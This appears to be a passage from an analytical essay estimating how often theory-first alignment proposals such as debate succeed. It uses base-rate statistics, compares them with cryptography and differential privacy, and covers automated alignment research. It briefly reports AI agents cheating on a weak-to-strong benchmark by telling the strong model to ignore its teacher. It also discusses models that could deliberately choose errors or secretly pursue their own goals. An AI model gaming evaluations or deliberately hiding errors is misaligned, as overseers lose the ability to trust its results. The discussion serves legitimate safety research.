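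The simplest calculation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n tests, the expected success rate is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Two successes in three tests give 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, which is also the chance that the next similar test succeeds.

These three results leave it very uncertain how often theory-first predictions hold. The probability that the true rate is below p is 4p<sup>3</sup> − 3p<sup>4</sup>, which is about 5% when p is 0.25 and 95% when p is 0.90, so the 90% interval runs from about 25% to 90%.

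Changing how one case counts moves the estimate a long way:

| How the forecaster counts the tests | Successes | Expected rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 of 3 | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Debate counts as a failure | 1 of 3 | 40% | 10% to 75% |
| The test of prover–estimator debate doesn't count | 2 of 2 | 75% | 37% to 98% |

There is a reasonable case for each change. The original hope for debate was that both players would learn to tell the truth, but DeepMind's critic learned to attack solutions whether or not they were right. Someone who cares about that prediction would count debate as a failure, which would lower the chance that the true rate is above one half from 69% to 31%. The models that played prover–estimator debate were too weak to play it properly, so their failure may be only weak evidence against the theory.

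The result also depends on the starting assumption. Suppose a sceptic expects one success in ten, as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier cases. After the three tests, the sceptic's estimate rises only to 3 ÷ 13, or 23%.

The same method gives a much lower figure for adoption. None of the five proposals with the best-documented tests has clearly been adopted as designed, so the estimate is 1 ÷ 7, or 14%. If Deep Cogito's use of what it calls iterated distillation and amplification counts as adoption, the estimate is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. A forecaster who reports one number for "the payoff of theory" could therefore be off by a factor of four if the reader has a different payoff in mind.

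Irving's complaint about underpowered experiments is another reason not to rely on the 60% figure. Suppose a sound method passes a test 80% of the time, and a method with a hidden flaw passes 60% of the time. Someone who gave the method even odds of being sound should raise that to only 57% after a pass. No test of debate with trained models has deliberately included obfuscated arguments, so debate's success is weak evidence against the objection that worries theorists most.

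### The proposals nobody has tested

The calculation leaves out market making, doubly-efficient debate and quantilizers because nobody has trained a language model on them. Counting them as failures would be a mistake. In a medical study, a patient who is still alive at the end is called a censored observation, because researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Similarly, the wait for a trained test of market making is known to be at least six and a half years, but the length of the wait is no evidence of what the test would find.

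The expected success rate would fall from 60% to 38% if the three untested proposals were counted as failures, and rise to 75% if all three later succeeded. Leaving them out is better than either, but it assumes that untested proposals are about as good as tested ones. They could be worse if researchers skipped the ones they expected to fail. For example, Rohin Shah's doubts about whether market making would converge may have discouraged people from testing it. Untested proposals could also be just as good but have had fewer supporters with the computing budget to test them.

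Selection also affects the tests that did happen. Experimenters usually adjust a method until it works, then publish that version. If they try three versions and each has an independent 40% chance of looking successful by luck, at least one will do so 78% of the time. DeepMind's debates needed a word limit, and OpenAI got better results from a reward that violated its theorem's assumption, so both successes came from methods that differed somewhat from the theory.

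For the same reason, the calculation leaves out MONA, the training method based on an overseer's approval. Its proof and experiments appeared in the same paper, and papers that introduce a method seldom report that it failed.

Finally, the cases aren't independent. Irving is an author of both debate and prover–estimator debate, and Christiano is an author of debate and iterated amplification. These proposals share assumptions about judges, equilibria and what training can find, so they may succeed or fail together. Statisticians sometimes allow for this with an effective sample size,

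n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between cases. If r is 0.5, three tests are worth about 1.5 independent ones. The expected rate hardly changes, at 57%, but the interval widens to between 17% and 92%. Nobody has measured r, and a forecaster can only guess at it.

### Cryptography and privacy

With so few cases inside alignment, it is natural to look at other fields where the mathematics came first.

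The most closely related work is on interactive proofs, which supplied much of the mathematics for debate and prover–verifier games. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these proofs in 1985, and Babai independently proposed a similar idea that year. By 1990, theorists had shown that interactive proofs can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE. In 2013, the Pinocchio system reduced the work of checking a general computation to a practical level. In 2016, 31 years after the first papers, the cryptocurrency Zcash began using compact proofs to show that payments were valid without revealing who had paid whom.

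Differential privacy reached practical use faster. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined it in 2006 as a limit on how much any one person's data can affect what a system publishes. Adding or removing that person's data may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where the designer chooses ε. The US Census Bureau used a version for a map of commuting patterns in 2008. Google built it into the Chrome browser in 2014, Apple adopted it in 2016, and the Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census.

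Debate is eight and a half years old. At that age, differential privacy had just been deployed in a major browser, and interactive proofs would not be used in Zcash for more than two decades. Lack of adoption after eight years is therefore only mild evidence against an idea.

Both fields also show that a theoretical guarantee can fall short in practice. In 2018, a cryptographer working on Zcash found a mistake in the published proof system that experts had overlooked for years and that would have let someone create counterfeit coins. For the main redistricting data from the 2020 census, the Census Bureau set ε at 19.61, which allows a factor of more than 300 million. The bureau had practical reasons, and the formal limit may greatly overstate the real risk, but a bound that loose guarantees very little by itself. Quantilizers have the same weakness when the harm they are supposed to limit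 is already common.

The main difference is in what the theorems assume. In cryptography, the verifier is a program that does exactly what its designer specified, and the guarantee covers every cheating strategy an attacker could feasibly carry out. Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm that adds the noise, so it holds whatever anyone later does with the output. Debate, unlike either of these, depends on training reaching an equilibrium and on a person judging claims correctly, so a correct proof is weaker evidence that it will work in practice.

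Demand also differed. The Census Bureau changed its methods after finding that it could reconstruct individual records from its own published tables. AI companies may need a similarly clear failure of their current methods before they accept the drawbacks of more rigorous ones.

These examples also come from a list of successes. In 2001, Barak and colleagues formally defined program obfuscation, the scrambling of software so that it runs normally but reveals nothing else. Twenty years later, obfuscation was still far too slow for ordinary programs. A forecast based on that case would be gloomier. The outside cases are useful for judging how long adoption can take, but much less useful for judging how often it happens.

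### The dispute over theory and experiment

UK AISI's alignment team wants to combine theory and experiment. It aims for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet some standard if it has enough data, time and model capacity. Experiments would then provide evidence that training converges. Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes this approach as a middle ground. The team thinks that experiments on current models may be too weak to justify trusting much more capable ones, and that a full proof about a particular neural network is probably out of reach.

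Even a complete guarantee of this kind would usually allow a small rate of errors, and the standard mathematics treats those errors as random. UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might choose which questions to get wrong. A model that gets one question in 10,000 wrong is fairly safe if that question is random, but could be very dangerous if it is the one that matters most.

Irving argues that theory can describe situations that experiments can't yet reach. He told 80,000 Hours that current models can manage only a few turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy declines, while a superintelligent model should be able to keep going, as people do. Mathematics can at least model the longer debate. This is a fair point, and it makes the base rate harder to interpret. All three trained tests used models far less capable than those the theory is meant for, so even if all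 three had succeeded, the theory's most important predictions would remain untested.

Other alignment researchers expect that if advanced AI turns out to be safe, it will be mostly because of experiments. They accept that early theory did a lot to identify the problem, but see much less value in later attempts to solve it through theory alone. Practical work also builds skills and tools that don't show up in published papers. A company that has spent years getting models to criticise each other's work will be better at it when it matters, even if nobody learned much from any single experiment.

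They also worry that theory can discourage useful experiments. A worst-case argument may show that a method can't handle every problem, even though people need it to handle only some. No known fast method finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but delivery companies still plan good routes. If everyone had taken obfuscated arguments as a reason to give up on debate in 2020, nobody would have run the experiments of 2024 to 2026.

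In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026), who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the different criticism that the oversight proposals of around 2018 had little connection with their proposers' next work. Several of them worked on RLHF for language models and presented it as a step towards scalable oversight, but Ngo writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". Meanwhile RLHF helped turn language models into popular products, which Ngo believes sped up the race to build more powerful AI. On this account, the theory did affect practice, but largely by lending respectability to engineering that AI companies wanted for other reasons.

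Ngo's essay favours deeper scientific work on what intelligence is, applied to the neural networks companies are already building, rather than more experiments of the usual kind. Some of its claims concern people's motives, which outsiders can hardly check, and Christiano disputes how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success. The claim about timing fits the record better, since years passed before anyone tested debate and prover–verifier games by training models on them. But "never" is too strong now that OpenAI has trained models on one of these games and DeepMind on another, though neither company has said it uses the result in a product.

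Ngo also makes the testable suggestion that new oversight methods will be good enough to produce training data for current models but not good enough to supervise much more capable ones. If so, adoption would be a misleading measure of payoff, because companies would adopt the methods for the training data and not because they can supervise more capable models.

Part of this dispute is about which kind of work people can evaluate. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates research that looks like normal science, where experiments correct mistakes, from conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith considers conceptual work harder to evaluate, and notes that researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

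Formal proposals combine mathematical claims that can be checked with conceptual ones that are harder to settle. Anyone with the training can check the theorem about prover–estimator debate, and three outside researchers found an error in its first version. But no proof can settle the conceptual question of whether real-world arguments are stable enough for the theorem to apply. The proofs are therefore the easiest part of theory-first research to check, though whether they apply in practice matters more to a forecaster.

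One can be unsure about all this and still want some theoretical research. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research in fields such as complexity theory and game theory, partly in case today's dominant methods stop working as models improve. Such research can be worth funding even with a low chance of success, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reasons as other approaches.

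### When models do the research

The record comes from a period when people proved the theorems and ran the experiments, but models can now prove research-level theorems. Resolution cites the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an AI model disproved in 2026. Erdős had suggested in 1946 that, among n points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n.

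Models can also run alignment experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The score was the share of the gap that training closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance.

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after another five days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which the agents had not worked on. But it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to give that answer and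 ignore its teacher.

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods and improve them against public benchmarks. The methods targeted ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers suggested methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and the people could not revise theirs.

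In one comparison, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Human insight about where to look may therefore matter less than it used to when a good benchmark exists. But both groups had read the same literature, so the comparison doesn't show that they could have done without earlier human ideas.

Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks can measure, and they contrast these with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where success is much harder to measure. Formal proposals mostly address these harder problems. Automation should still allow many tests of them to be run sooner. For example, an agent could rerun debate training on mathematics problems, which have an answer key, with a slower baseline or with different word limits and judges. These tests would not measure how well the methods perform on questions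 without an answer key.

Resolution is betting that theory will become more valuable as research becomes cheaper. It says in its launch post that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", because proofs help people decide which of many machine-generated ideas deserve attention. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and an experiment passes 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. A third of the ideas that pass will be good. If ideas must also pass an equally reliable and independent theoretical check, 69% of those that pass both will be good.

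The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million for theory-first research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it their largest grant for technical AI safety. The grant shows that one funder is hopeful about theory, but it isn't evidence that theory produces results. It could relieve the shortage of people, since Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

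The strongest reply comes from four researchers at the British institute, including Irving. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new model is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. They call proving a theorem a crisp task, meaning that it has a clear test of success. Deciding what the theorem implies about a real model is a fuzzy task, and people may make systematic errors in judging it. Training on human approval would then leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

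Their other concern is how to combine the evidence. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and then ten studies each find a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is still a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the studies are worthless, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 5%, or 50 times higher.

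Debate and iterated amplification may not fix this. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols assume someone can judge each small question correctly and that the answers are easy to combine. But a safety assessment has to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another in complicated ways. They suggest testing new protocols by sandwiching, with experts as graders, and by trying them on finished research projects too recent for a model to have seen.

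Resolution cites these worries and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time. The two sides have some people in common, so it's unsurprising that they agree about most of the difficulties. They differ mainly in emphasis, and the evidence so far doesn't show which emphasis is right.

The same problem limits how quickly automation can improve the estimate of the base rate. If copies of one model ran a hundred tests of formal proposals and the results had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent tests. With a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much as nine. A forecaster would learn more from a few tests by teams that used different models, judges and tasks.
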